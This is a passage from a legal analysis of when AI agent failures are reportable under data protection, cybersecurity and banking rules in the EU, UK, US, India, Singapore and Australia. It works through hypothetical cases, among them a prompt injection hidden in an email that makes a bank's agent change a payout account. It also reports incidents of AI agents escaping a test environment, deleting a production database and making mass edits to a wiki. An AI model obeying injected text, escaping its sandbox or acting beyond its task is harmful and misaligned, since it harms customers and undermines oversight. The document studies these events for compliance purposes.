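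| Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act | Unauthorised access, collection, use, disclosure, copying, modification or disposal, or loss of a device | If significant harm is likely, or 500 or more people are affected | Possibly reportable | Exempt if wholly internal, otherwise reportable |

In Australia, the duty to protect personal information covers more than the duty to report a breach. Organisations must protect the information from misuse, interference, loss and unauthorised access, modification or disclosure, according to an article by the law firm Sparke Helmore on AI agents that break into systems. The definition of an "eligible data breach", which organisations must report, does not include misuse or modification. A bank could therefore fail to protect the customer in case B and still have nothing to report. In case C, once the bank suspects an eligible breach, it must make a reasonable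 and prompt assessment within 30 days. If it locks the workspace before anyone comes to serious harm, and such harm is no longer likely, there is no eligible breach.

Every US state has its own breach law. Many follow California's in requiring unauthorised acquisition, and the attacker in case B acquired nothing. Case C is notifiable under these laws only if someone obtained the records, or the bank reasonably believes so, and the records contain a listed combination, such as a name with a Social Security number. New York's law also covers unauthorised access without acquisition, and signs that somebody viewed, used or altered the data count as evidence of access, so case B is at least arguably notifiable there.

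American banks are also subject to federal guidance from 2005, under which they should tell their main federal regulator as soon as possible about unauthorised access to, or use of, sensitive customer information. They need to tell customers only if the information has been misused or misuse is reasonably possible. The regulator might therefore learn of case C even if no customer does.

HIPAA is unusual because its definition of a breach includes impermissible use. A hospital agent that used patient records for a forbidden purpose could create a reportable breach without showing them to anyone new. Under the GDPR, the same misuse would be unlawful processing with no duty to notify. HIPAA also presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach, and to rebut that presumption the hospital must weigh the type of data, who received it, whether anyone actually viewed it, and how far the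 hospital has reduced the risk. HIPAA's definition of a breach does not mention alteration, and it is debatable whether changing a record on a stranger's instructions counts as "use".

Singapore has the broadest definition of the five. It includes copying and modification, which describe cases C and B respectively almost exactly. A separate provision exempts any breach that occurs only within an organisation. If only the bank's own staff could open the workspace, the bank would not have to report the breach, even with 3,000 people affected. If outsiders could open it and had probably done so, the number of people affected would be enough to require a report within three days of the bank concluding that the breach is notifiable. In case B, a single affected customer could be enough, because regulations treat certain combinations of data, including a name with a bank account number, as capable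 of causing significant harm. Although the bank's own agent made the change on the bank's own system, the instruction came from outside, so it would be odd to call the breach purely internal.

### Can software be an employee acting in good faith?

California's law makes an exception for personal information that an "employee or agent" of a business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes, as long as nobody then uses it or discloses it further without authority. The typical case is a clerk who opens the wrong file and closes it again. An AI agent can make the same mistake, and the word "agent" could be read to cover it.

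However, "agent" there has its older legal meaning of a person or organisation that acts on another's behalf, such as a broker. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, describes a computer program as an instrument of its user and says it cannot be an agent. Good faith is also hard to apply to software, since it normally means a person's honesty of purpose. A court could look instead at the good faith of the staff who set the AI agent its task, but that would stretch the wording.

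HIPAA's exception for unintentional access raises a similar problem. It covers access by a member of the workforce, or by a person acting under the organisation's authority, if the access is in good faith, is within the scope of that authority and does not lead to further impermissible use or disclosure. HIPAA defines the workforce as employees, volunteers, trainees and other persons under the organisation's direct control. A hospital may well control its AI agent directly, but the agent is not a person under the rules, which define a person as a human being or legal entity.

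A business could reply that these exceptions exist to spare people alarming letters about data that stayed with trusted people, and that this purpose applies equally when software fetched the data. That argument is reasonable, but the business may not need it. If an AI agent is only an instrument, nobody new acquires a record when the agent opens it, because the business already had it. The business would then need to consider only the people who saw the data afterwards, some of whom might be employees who qualify for the exception themselves. If an unauthorised outsider obtained the data, the exception would not apply even if a human clerk had opened the record.

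So the agent's legal status probably matters less than it seems, and it matters least when there is a prompt injection. An agent that collects customer records because it followed an attacker's hidden instructions is not acting for the bank's purposes, so the exception would not protect the bank even if a court treated the agent as an employee.

### The EU's plan to require fewer reports

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws. Organisations would have to report a breach only if it was likely to result in a high risk to people, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025). According to *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, the aim is to focus on higher-risk incidents.

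Under the proposed test, companies would no longer have to tell authorities about breaches that pose some risk but not a high one. High risk is already the threshold for telling affected people, so neither they nor the authority would have to be told. The EDPB's example of the departing employee is one such breach. The company currently has to report the copying to the authority but need not write to its clients, and under the new test it would probably not have to report it to anyone. This example is also the closest official precedent for an agent that misuses valid access. Case B would almost certainly go unreported. Case C would too, unless outsiders could open the workspace or the records were especially sensitive.

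Data protection authorities do not seem worried by this. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a regulators' opinion on the Omnibus welcomes the change to breach notification. The authorities may be glad to receive fewer minor reports. But their experience is mostly with lost laptops, misdirected emails and hackers, so they may misjudge which agent errors are minor.

The change is not yet law. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the high-risk test and the 96-hour deadline. It would also have the EDPB publish lists of circumstances in which a breach is, or is not, likely to create a high risk. If the EDPB included common agent errors, the lists could settle how to treat them. The draft would keep the duty to record every breach internally.

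EU member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would give organisations 96 hours to notify a breach and change which breaches they must notify, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Organisations would report through a national entry point in each country, whereas the Commission had wanted a single one for the whole EU, White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

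The European Parliament has been slower. Its lawmakers presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), but in early October its political camps still disagreed widely (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The two institutions can start negotiating only when Parliament has agreed a position (The Brussels Times, 2026, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until they adopt a text and it takes effect, banks in the EU must apply the current risk test and the 72-hour deadline. The UK is outside this process, so if the final text keeps the high-risk test, a bank could have to report an agent's mistake in London but not the same mistake in Frankfurt.

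## When is an agent's action a reportable cyber incident?

Cybersecurity laws can require a report even when no personal data is involved, because they protect data and services of every kind. They differ in what counts as an incident. For some, damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data is enough. Others also require that the event was unauthorised, and a few require an attacker. Case B, in which hidden text in an email makes an agent change a customer's payout account, shows these differences best. An attacker is involved but never breaks into anything, and the agent has permission to change payout accounts.

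Some of the general laws don't apply to banks. In the EU, DORA replaces NIS2 for them, and the UK leaves them to their financial regulators. We can see how the general rules work by moving the same facts to an online marketplace with 400,000 users in the EU, where an agent changes a seller's payout account.

### Damage without an attacker

Under the European Union's NIS2 directive, an agent's mistake can be an incident even if no one acted maliciously. Article 6 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, and mentions neither malice nor authorisation. The early warning due within 24 hours must state, where applicable, whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act, which suggests that other events are reportable too.

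The marketplace's version of case B is also an incident, and I think it is wrong to call it a "near miss". The seller's record changed, so the integrity of stored data was compromised while the wrong account number was on file. No money moved, which affects how serious the incident was. A near miss would be an email that a filter caught before the agent read it.

The directive's general severity test applies to most sectors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets specific criteria for cloud services, marketplaces, search engines, social networks and some other digital companies. Under these criteria, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause a death, considerable damage to someone's health, the theft of trade secrets, or a direct loss of more than 500,000 euros or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

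Each type of company then has its own criteria. For a marketplace, a compromise of data is significant if it affects more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. But if the marketplace suspects a malicious action, any compromise of the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data related to its service is significant, however few users it affects.

Malice is not part of the definition of an incident, but it makes a large difference to which incidents companies must report. In case B, one seller's record changes for a short time, and the marketplace must send a warning within 24 hours because somebody attacked it. In case C, an agent accidentally exposes the records of 3,000 users (0.75% of the total). This is far below the 20,000 needed, so the marketplace probably has nothing to report under NIS2, although it may have to report a data breach under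 the GDPR.

The 40 duplicate payments in case A would be hard to classify as an incident, since the agent corrupted no data and interrupted no service. Even if they were an incident, 90,000 euros is below the threshold for any company with a turnover of at least 1.8 million euros. The regulation counts repeated incidents as one if they have the same apparent root cause, at least two occur within six months, and their combined losses pass the financial threshold. The words "capable of causing" also leave some room for argument, because the agent was losing 30,000 euros a day and would have passed 500,000 euros on the seventeenth day if nobody had stopped it. The regulation does not specify how long a company should assume that an error would have continued.

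Outages are simpler because a cloud service that is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes has had a significant incident, whatever the cause. If a large enough EU company lost its production database to a coding agent, as PocketOS did, and its customers could not use the service for an hour, the company would have to report the incident.

NIS2 is in force, and the European Union's consolidated text still has the December 2022 wording. The Commission proposed targeted amendments in January 2026.

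The UK is moving towards a similar but slightly broader definition. Its present regulations, from 2018, require an actual adverse effect on the security of network and information systems. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend the definition to events that could affect those systems, even if they compromised no data, according to a summary by Comms Council UK (2026). An email with hidden instructions could count as an incident even if the agent ignored it, but it would be reportable only if its impact was significant or likely to become so. Companies would have 24 hours for a first notification and 72 hours for a full one.

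The Bill was close to becoming law at the end of November 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Compliance Hub (2026) does not expect the main duties to take effect until around 2028, because they depend on further regulations.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a late government amendment, dated 19 October, that deals with AI directly. It is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If so, the government could look for agent failures itself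 instead of waiting for a report, though the details again depend on later regulations.

### Laws that require a lack of authorisation

US public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The duty comes from Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules define an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, on or conducted through a company's information systems. An incident must jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of the information in them.

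When the SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, it said that an accidental occurrence is "unauthorized", so there can be an incident without any malicious activity. Its example, which is very close to case C, was a company that accidentally exposes customer data and so allows unauthorised access to it. The company would then have to consider whether the exposure was material.

The four cases fail the materiality test, which depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the event important. A single reversed account change would not be material. The exposure of 3,000 records at a bank with 400,000 customers probably would not be either, unless it revealed something worse about the bank's controls. The four days run from when the company decides that an incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. Five US banking associations petitioned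 the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, but the disclosure duty was still in force when Merken and Scarcella described it in September 2026.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires a company to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. Reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal body that helps defend essential services. An incident must actually jeopardise information or an information system "without lawful authority", so near misses do not count.

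The duty takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. A company should check the final text before relying on the proposal's wording. Under the proposal, which covers banks, an incident is serious enough to report if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affects the safety of operations, or disrupts business. Some unauthorised access through a supplier also qualifies, but a single altered record would not.

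CIRCIA also excludes incidents that somebody causes in good faith while responding to a specific request from the system's owner, which could exempt many agent accidents from reporting. The exception most obviously covers security testers, but CISA also gave the example of a contractor who causes an outage by mistakenly misconfiguring a device during the contracted work. A provider that runs an agent for a bank is much like that contractor. If its agent put records in the wrong workspace while doing the job the bank had requested, the bank would have a decent argument that it need not report.

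India has the shortest deadline. Since June 2022, CERT-In, the national cyber response agency, has required companies to report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. India's rules define a cybersecurity incident as a real or suspected event that violates a security policy and leads to unauthorised access, disruption or unauthorised changes to data, among other results. The policy can be implicit, which makes the definition easier to apply to agents, because few companies will have written down every action an agent must not take.

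CERT-In's list of 20 reportable types includes data leaks, incidents affecting digital payment systems, and attacks or suspicious activity affecting AI software. Case B fits the last type well. But in later guidance CERT-In reserved the six-hour deadline for more serious events, such as large-scale intrusions and data breaches or leaks. Under that guidance, a bank would probably have to report case C within six hours if outsiders could see the records, but not case B, which involved a single altered account.

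### Exploited flaws and malicious actors

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places its reporting duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They also cover products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). A bank that builds an agent for its own use is not a manufacturer, and an agent that runs purely as an online service is mostly outside the Act.

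A manufacturer must report an "actively exploited vulnerability", which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in a system without the owner's permission. It must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

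Suppose the agent in case B is a product the bank bought and installed. The email's author is a malicious actor, and the bank gave no permission. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and susceptibility to hidden instructions fits that definition. So the manufacturer would seem to have a duty to report, even though the bank may have none. But every agent built on a language model has this susceptibility to some degree, and it is unclear whether a manufacturer should report it once or each time a new email exploits it.

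The manufacturer's reporting deadline starts only once it learns of the attack, and that depends on the bank. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a customer complaint or a media report can start the deadline, but the manufacturer does not have to search its older products for problems. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), if the weakness is in another company's component, the maker of the final product must still report once it confirms that its product is affected. A language model inside an agent could be such a component.

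The requirement of a malicious actor is hard to apply when an agent exploits a flaw. During the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's tool for installing software packages. HSF Kramer notes that OpenAI neither instructed nor foresaw this, and that it reported the flaw to the vendor. If the same thing happened now, the vendor could argue that there was no malicious actor because nobody meant any harm.

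The vendor would probably still have to report under the Act's other heading, "severe incidents", which does not require malice. An incident is severe if it affects, or could affect, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. But if the vendor considered only the first heading, the authorities might never hear of a flaw that an AI model had already used.

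The table applies the definitions to case B. The NIS2 row is about the marketplace, the UK row about a company that the Bill covers, and the Cyber Resilience Act row about the manufacturer of an installed agent.

| Law | What makes an event count | When it is serious enough | First deadline | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Damage to data or services | Specific criteria for digital companies, a general test for others | 24 hours from awareness | Reportable, because somebody attacked |
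| UK Bill | An actual or possible adverse effect on systems | Significant impact, actual or likely | 24 hours from awareness | An incident, but probably too small |
| SEC Item 1.05 | An unauthorised occurrence, including an accident | Material to investors | Four business days from the decision on materiality | An incident, but not material |
| CIRCIA (as proposed) | Actual jeopardy without lawful authority | Substantial loss, serious impact or disruption | 72 hours from reasonable belief | An incident, but too small |
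| India's directions | A listed type of event, real or suspected | Serious events, on CERT-In's later guidance | Six hours from noticing | Arguable |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A malicious actor exploits a flaw, or a severe incident | No minimum for exploited flaws | 24 hours from awareness | Probably reportable |

### Three meanings of "unauthorised"

The SEC, CIRCIA and Indian rows all depend on the assumption that the change in case B was unauthorised. A bank's lawyers could dispute that, because "unauthorised" can refer to the person behind an action, the credential used, or the purpose for which the bank granted access.

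| Meaning | An action is unauthorised if ... | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | somebody without permission caused it or gained access through it | Unauthorised | Depends on who opened the workspace |
| Credential | the account had no permission to take it | Authorised | Authorised |
| Purpose | it was outside the job for which the bank gave access | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |

The credential meaning has some support in US criminal law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant used a valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he did not exceed authorised access under the main federal hacking statute, because he was entitled to obtain that information, even for an improper reason. By the same logic, the agent's change in case B would be authorised, because its account had permission to edit payout details.

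I don't think this reasoning applies to incident reporting. *Van Buren* was about whether to punish the rightful holder of a login, and courts have good reasons to read criminal statutes narrowly. A reporting duty doesn't punish anyone for the incident itself. Also, nobody would call a thief who logs in with a stolen password authorised, but under the credential meaning the thief would be, because the account has permission.

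English law has applied a narrower test of permission. In 1999, the House of Lords heard an extradition case about an American Express employee who could open all customers' accounts of a certain kind but had permission to view only those assigned to her. It held that her permission did not extend to the other accounts. Applying this test to an agent would mean comparing each action with the task the bank gave it. The Commission's 2024 regulation also treats misuse of access rights as a security matter, since under its recitals companies should guard against such misuse by employees.

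The person meaning is enough to cover case B, because the email's author had no right to redirect a customer's money and used the bank's own agent to do it. It makes little difference that the author never logged in, just as a forged letter does not become authorised merely because the clerk who receives it has access to the files. CIRCIA's phrase "lawful authority" fits this meaning too, since the author had none.

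Human approval makes it harder to classify the change as unauthorised. Heuking's *When AI Is Hijacked* (2026) sensibly recommends that a person confirm sensitive actions such as payments. But if the agent presents the altered account as a routine update and an employee clicks "approve", someone with real authority has approved the change. The bank could still call it unauthorised because the employee was deceived, but the records would contain a human approval as well as a valid credential.

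A rule that covers accidents needs the purpose meaning of "unauthorised", or something like it. In case C, nobody without permission caused the agent to copy the 3,000 records, so under the person meaning there was no unauthorised act unless an unauthorised person opened the workspace. The SEC's statement about accidents avoids this problem by treating any accidental occurrence as unauthorised. As a result, a great many trivial errors formally count as incidents, and whether they are reportable depends almost entirely on the severity threshold. That seems acceptable for a rule that covers only material events, but less so in India, where companies have six hours to report.

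A similar problem arises with attacks on the AI model itself. *A new day has dawned* (Gold, 2026) describes model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model thousands of queries and uses the answers to build an approximate copy. Each query looks legitimate and the attacker uses the system as designed, so there is no unauthorised access in the traditional sense. The queries are wrong only because of their purpose, which is hard to tell from a single query.

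A bank can answer only the credential question from its logs. To apply the person meaning, an investigator has to find the email and connect it with the change, and to apply the purpose meaning, they have to know what the task was. NIS2's deadlines, like the GDPR's, start only once the company is reasonably certain of the incident. An investigator who checks only whether the account had permission may close the matter before the deadlines start.

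### When the firm that acted has nothing to report

In case D, the bank's agent submits false forms on an outside organisation's website. That organisation, as the victim, has its usual reporting duties, but HSF Kramer considers the position of the attacker's side less clear. The clearer duty to report therefore falls on the organisation that knows least about what happened.

A false form sent to an outside organisation that NIS2 covers doesn't obviously compromise its data, because the website is meant to accept submissions from the public. The best argument for an incident is that the forms damaged the authenticity of stored data, particularly if the agent used real people's names. Even then, a handful of forms would not be significant under the general test, but a much larger number could be. OpenAI's agents made around 13,000 edits to one wiki in a week, and traffic on that scale could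 disrupt a small service badly enough that its operator would have to report it.

The operator would first have to learn what had happened. Under the Commission's regulation, a company must promptly assess a possible incident that it hears about from a third party, such as a customer, an authority or a newspaper. A message from the bank would be enough to trigger this duty, but NIS2 does not require the bank to send one. The Philadelphia police waited about ten weeks for a similar message.

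The same directive gives a company like the bank almost no reason to report to its own authorities. Article 23 requires a company to report incidents with a significant impact on the provision of "their services", meaning its own, and in case D those ran normally. I doubt that a regulator would apply Article 23 to an event that left those services unaffected, even though the test of significance includes considerable damage to other people and the definition of an incident is not limited to a company's own systems. Read on their own, those parts might cover an agent that wrecks somebody else's database, but they describe which incidents affecting a company's services are serious.

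The American definitions are narrower still. The SEC's rule covers only incidents that jeopardise the public company's own systems or information, and CIRCIA covers only incidents that the reporting company itself experienced. If the agent's behaviour led to a lawsuit large enough to matter to investors, the bank might have to disclose the lawsuit, but not under Item 1.05. India is a partial exception. CERT-In requires companies to report listed incidents they notice, and the wording does not limit this to incidents on their own systems. If the false forms involved identity theft, an Indian bank that discovered them would have some reason to report.

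Criminal law does not fill this gap in the reporting rules. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the main offence only if they intend to secure access and know that it is unauthorised. Another offence covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and "doing an act" includes causing an act to be done. HSF Kramer thinks those words may be broad enough to cover an autonomous agent. But somebody must still have known that the act was unauthorised, and the bank's staff did not know that the agent would submit the forms. The Act also creates no duty to notify a regulator, even if someone is convicted.

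When AI providers' agents act on outsiders' systems during tests, the providers are in the same position as the bank. Merken and Scarcella write that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear US duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors, consumer harm or sector-specific trigger. Other countries are mostly no stricter. Schwab and colleagues found that binding duties in the twenty jurisdictions they examined mostly fall on the companies that deploy, buy or host AI systems, because older laws regulated those companies for other reasons.

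The bank could still report case D voluntarily. NIS2 allows companies to report incidents, threats and near misses even when they have no duty to, and the Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report a flaw or an incident affecting a product's security. Under both laws, making a mandatory report does not in itself increase a company's liability, and the Cyber Resilience Act gives voluntary reports the same protection. That Act also allows the national response team to deal with mandatory reports first.

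## When must a financial firm tell its supervisor?

Banks also have to report incidents to their financial supervisors. Most of the supervisors' rules define an incident broadly enough to include an agent's mistakes, and few require an attacker. The rules differ in how much harm or disruption makes an incident reportable, and a bank's duty to report can depend on details as small as whether one affected customer lives abroad.

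### What supervisors want to know

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They adopted the 36-hour reporting rule in *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). They said they wanted early warning of threats to banks and the wider financial system, and a chance to assess the danger to the affected bank and act on it. Reports would also help them arrange technical assistance from the Treasury, advise banks, and compare incidents across the industry.

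The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has similar aims. In *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026), it also takes an interest in how far firms depend on outside suppliers, whose failures have recently been the most common root cause of incidents.

Most of these aims concern problems that could spread or make a bank fail. The 40 duplicate payments in case A do not threaten financial stability, but a supervisor would learn from them that the bank let an agent pay out money for three days without adequate checks. EU law takes some account of such small failures. According to the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), recurring minor incidents with a similar cause can indicate significant weaknesses in a firm's risk management.

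### DORA's test for a major incident

DORA, the EU's resilience law for financial firms, has applied since January 2025 and defines two kinds of incident. An ICT-related incident compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A payment-related incident only has to harm payment data or payment services, whether or not ICT is involved. Banks must report major incidents of either kind. The payment definition fits AI agent failures better because it does not require a security failure.

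Under the Commission's 2024 regulation, an incident is "major" if it affects critical services and either involves successful malicious access that could lead to data losses or meets at least two of six thresholds. An incident affects critical services if it affects the systems that support a bank's critical or important functions, affects financial services for which the bank needs authorisation, or involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the bank's systems.

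A companion measure, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on reporting time limits, requires the bank to send an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. The initial notification is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of it.

### Did cases A and C affect a critical service?

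In case A, the answer depends on whose payments the agent was making. A bank needs authorisation to carry out customers' payments, so if the agent debited customers twice, it affected a critical service. If it was paying the bank's own suppliers, it didn't disrupt any customer's service, and paying suppliers doesn't require authorisation. The bank then has nothing to report under DORA, however much money the agent sent, unless the supplier payments system supports a critical function for some other reason.

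Case C is harder. The agent copied 3,000 customer records into a separate workspace, where the copy was exposed. The database they came from almost certainly supports critical functions, but it kept working normally. The bank could argue that the incident affected only the workspace. A supervisor could reply that a customer database is partly meant to keep its contents confidential, so a leak affects it even if it never goes down. The regulation does not settle this. Its recitals suggest that the Commission wrote the tests for critical services and data losses mainly to capture intrusions.

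Neither case, as described, involves malicious access. If a thief had opened the workspace in case C, the bank would have to report. The thief's access would itself count as affecting critical services, and because it could lead to data losses, the incident would not have to meet any other threshold.

In case B, malicious text hidden in an email caused the bank's agent to change a customer's payout account. If using the agent in this way counts as "access" to the bank's systems, the incident is major under DORA, even though it involved one account and staff reversed the change. The bank's best argument is that only the agent had access. The counterargument is that an attacker who can change records through an agent also has access. On that view, banks would have to report every successful prompt injection that could damage data, which would probably produce many more reports than the Commission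 had in mind.

### Counting the thresholds

If cases A and C did affect critical services, each must still meet two thresholds. The table assumes that the payments in case A were customers' payments.

| Threshold | When an incident meets it | Case A | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value, among other tests | Not met, unless the service is very small | Not met, at 0.75% of customers |
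| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a material loss of clients, or inability to meet regulatory requirements | Possible | Possible |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime in a critical service | Met | Met |
| Countries | An impact in two or more EU member states | Met if an affected customer is in another member state | The same |
| Data losses | Damage to data that harms the bank's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | Not met | Arguable |
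| Cost | Costs and losses above 100,000 euros | Close | Unlikely |

Both cases meet the duration threshold. The payments continued for three days, and the records in case C may have been open for weeks. A bank that discovers an incident late must measure its duration from when it began, as far as the logs allow. Late discovery therefore makes an incident more likely to be reportable, which helps the rules catch data movement that goes unnoticed at first.

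The countries threshold has no minimum number of customers. The bank must consider how significant the impact abroad is, but one customer in another member state could be enough. A bank in Luxembourg, where many workers live across the border, would meet this threshold far more often than a local savings bank that made the same mistake.

Case A could meet the cost threshold even if the bank recovers all the duplicate payments. The bank must count what it pays to compensate customers, and it may not subtract money it later recovers. If it refunds 90,000 euros to customers and every payee returns the duplicate payment, the loss still counts as 90,000 euros. Staff overtime, legal advice and forensic work count too. Another 10,001 euros of such costs would take the total over the 100,000 euro threshold, so a thorough investigation could itself make the incident reportable.

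The number of transactions affected could also matter if the bank defines the affected service narrowly. Forty duplicate payments are a tiny share of all the payments a bank of this size makes. But if the agent runs a specialised service that averages fewer than 400 payments a day, they are more than 10% of that service's daily average.

In case C, if the leak leaves the bank unable to meet a regulatory requirement, that one fact counts towards the thresholds for both data losses and reputation. The bank could object that the leak shows it failed to protect data in the past, not that the leak has made it unable to comply. It might win that argument and still have to report, because duration and a single foreign customer would be enough.

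So case A is probably reportable if the agent was handling customers' payments, since it has to meet only one more threshold and could do so in several ways. Whether case C is reportable depends almost entirely on whether the leak affected a critical service. If the leak is a personal data breach, the bank still has its separate duty under the GDPR.

### Several small incidents with one cause

Suppose case A met only the duration threshold, with no foreign customers and total costs of 95,000 euros, so the bank did not report it. Ten weeks later the same fault returns, and the agent sends ten more duplicates worth 22,500 euros before staff stop it that afternoon. Neither incident is major by itself, but together they cost at least 117,500 euros and the first lasted three days, so they meet both the cost and duration thresholds.

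Most banks must add together incidents that occur within six months and have the same apparent root cause, as digital companies must under the NIS2 rules. If the combined incidents meet DORA's test, they count as one major incident. Banks must check for recurring incidents every month. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and found that assessing each one separately can miss accumulating harm. The paper contrasts DORA's grouping rule with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which have no working equivalent.

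The rule works only if the bank recognises that the causes match. The standard DORA report form sorts root causes into broad types, such as system failure, process failure and human error, and an agent's mistake could reasonably go under any of these. If staff record the first batch of duplicates as a software fault and the second as a badly worded instruction from an employee, the bank may not connect them in its monthly check. A model update between the two incidents would make the comparison even harder. Banks would do better to record which agent acted, on which model version and with what instructions.

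### The American test of material disruption

The US rule has a broad definition and a high threshold. A "computer-security incident" is an occurrence that does actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its contents, so a near miss that did no actual harm does not count. Two commenters asked the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC to exclude incidents with non-malicious causes. The agencies refused, and confirmed that the definition covers incidents "from whatever cause".

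The bank must report the incident only if it has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to do so. The disruption must affect either the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers, a business line whose failure would cost it a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value, or operations whose failure would threaten US financial stability. Neither case A nor case C meets this test. For case C, the bank's regulator would have to rely on the older guidance about unauthorised access to customer information.

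The agencies' original proposal also counted violations of a bank's security or acceptable-use policies as incidents. That definition would have fit many agent errors, because an agent that strays from its task may break the bank's policy without damaging any system. Commenters said such violations would rarely be serious enough to report promptly, and the agencies dropped them from the definition. The change probably makes little difference to what banks report, since a violation would still have had to cause material disruption to be reportable.

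There is also a gap in what suppliers must report to banks. A company that provides certain services to a bank must tell the bank about an incident that materially disrupts those services for at least four hours, or is likely to. If a supplier's AI agent pays the wrong people for three days but causes no outage, the incident does not clearly meet that test. Unless the contract requires more, the bank may have to find the error itself. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included the rule in June 2026.

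### New York's link to other reporting duties

Banks and insurers licensed in New York have an additional duty under Part 500, the state's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) defines a cybersecurity event as any act or attempt, successful or not, to gain unauthorised access to an information system or its contents, or to disrupt or misuse them. Because the definition includes misuse, it can cover prompt injection. The email in case B is an attempt to misuse the bank's system, even though its author never logged in.

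"Act or attempt" fits accidents less well because it suggests intentional wrongdoing, and the agents in cases A and C were carrying out their assigned tasks. A regulator could argue that an agent's unintended copying of records is an act that misuses information, but the more natural reading is that the definition is about attackers, including dishonest insiders.

A firm must report an event that is reasonably likely to cause material harm to a material part of its normal operations, or that leads to ransomware in a material part of its systems. It must also report any event that affects the firm and requires it to notify another government or supervisory body. The firm has 72 hours to report after it determines that a reportable incident has occurred, according to *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, Big I New York's guide for insurance agents.

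Because of the link to other duties, a different law can make a small event reportable in New York. If an intruder opens the workspace in case C and the bank must tell a data protection authority, even one outside the United States, it must also tell its New York supervisor. For the same reason, if the EU raises its threshold for reporting data breaches, New York's supervisor will hear about fewer of them.

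### What changed in Australia after APRA's letter

CPS 234, one of two relevant standards from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), covers information security. A bank must tell APRA within 72 hours of becoming aware of an actual or potential compromise of information security that materially affected, or could have materially affected, the bank or its customers. It must also tell APRA about any information security incident that it has reported to another regulator, in Australia or abroad.

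The words "potential to" mean that some near misses are reportable. In case B, the change of payout account could have cost a customer a great deal of money, but staff happened to reverse it in time. It is debatable whether the potential harm to one customer is material, but the bank would have a stronger reason to report if the same email could have worked on thousands of accounts. Case C becomes reportable if the exposure could have materially affected customers, or if the bank notifies the privacy regulator.

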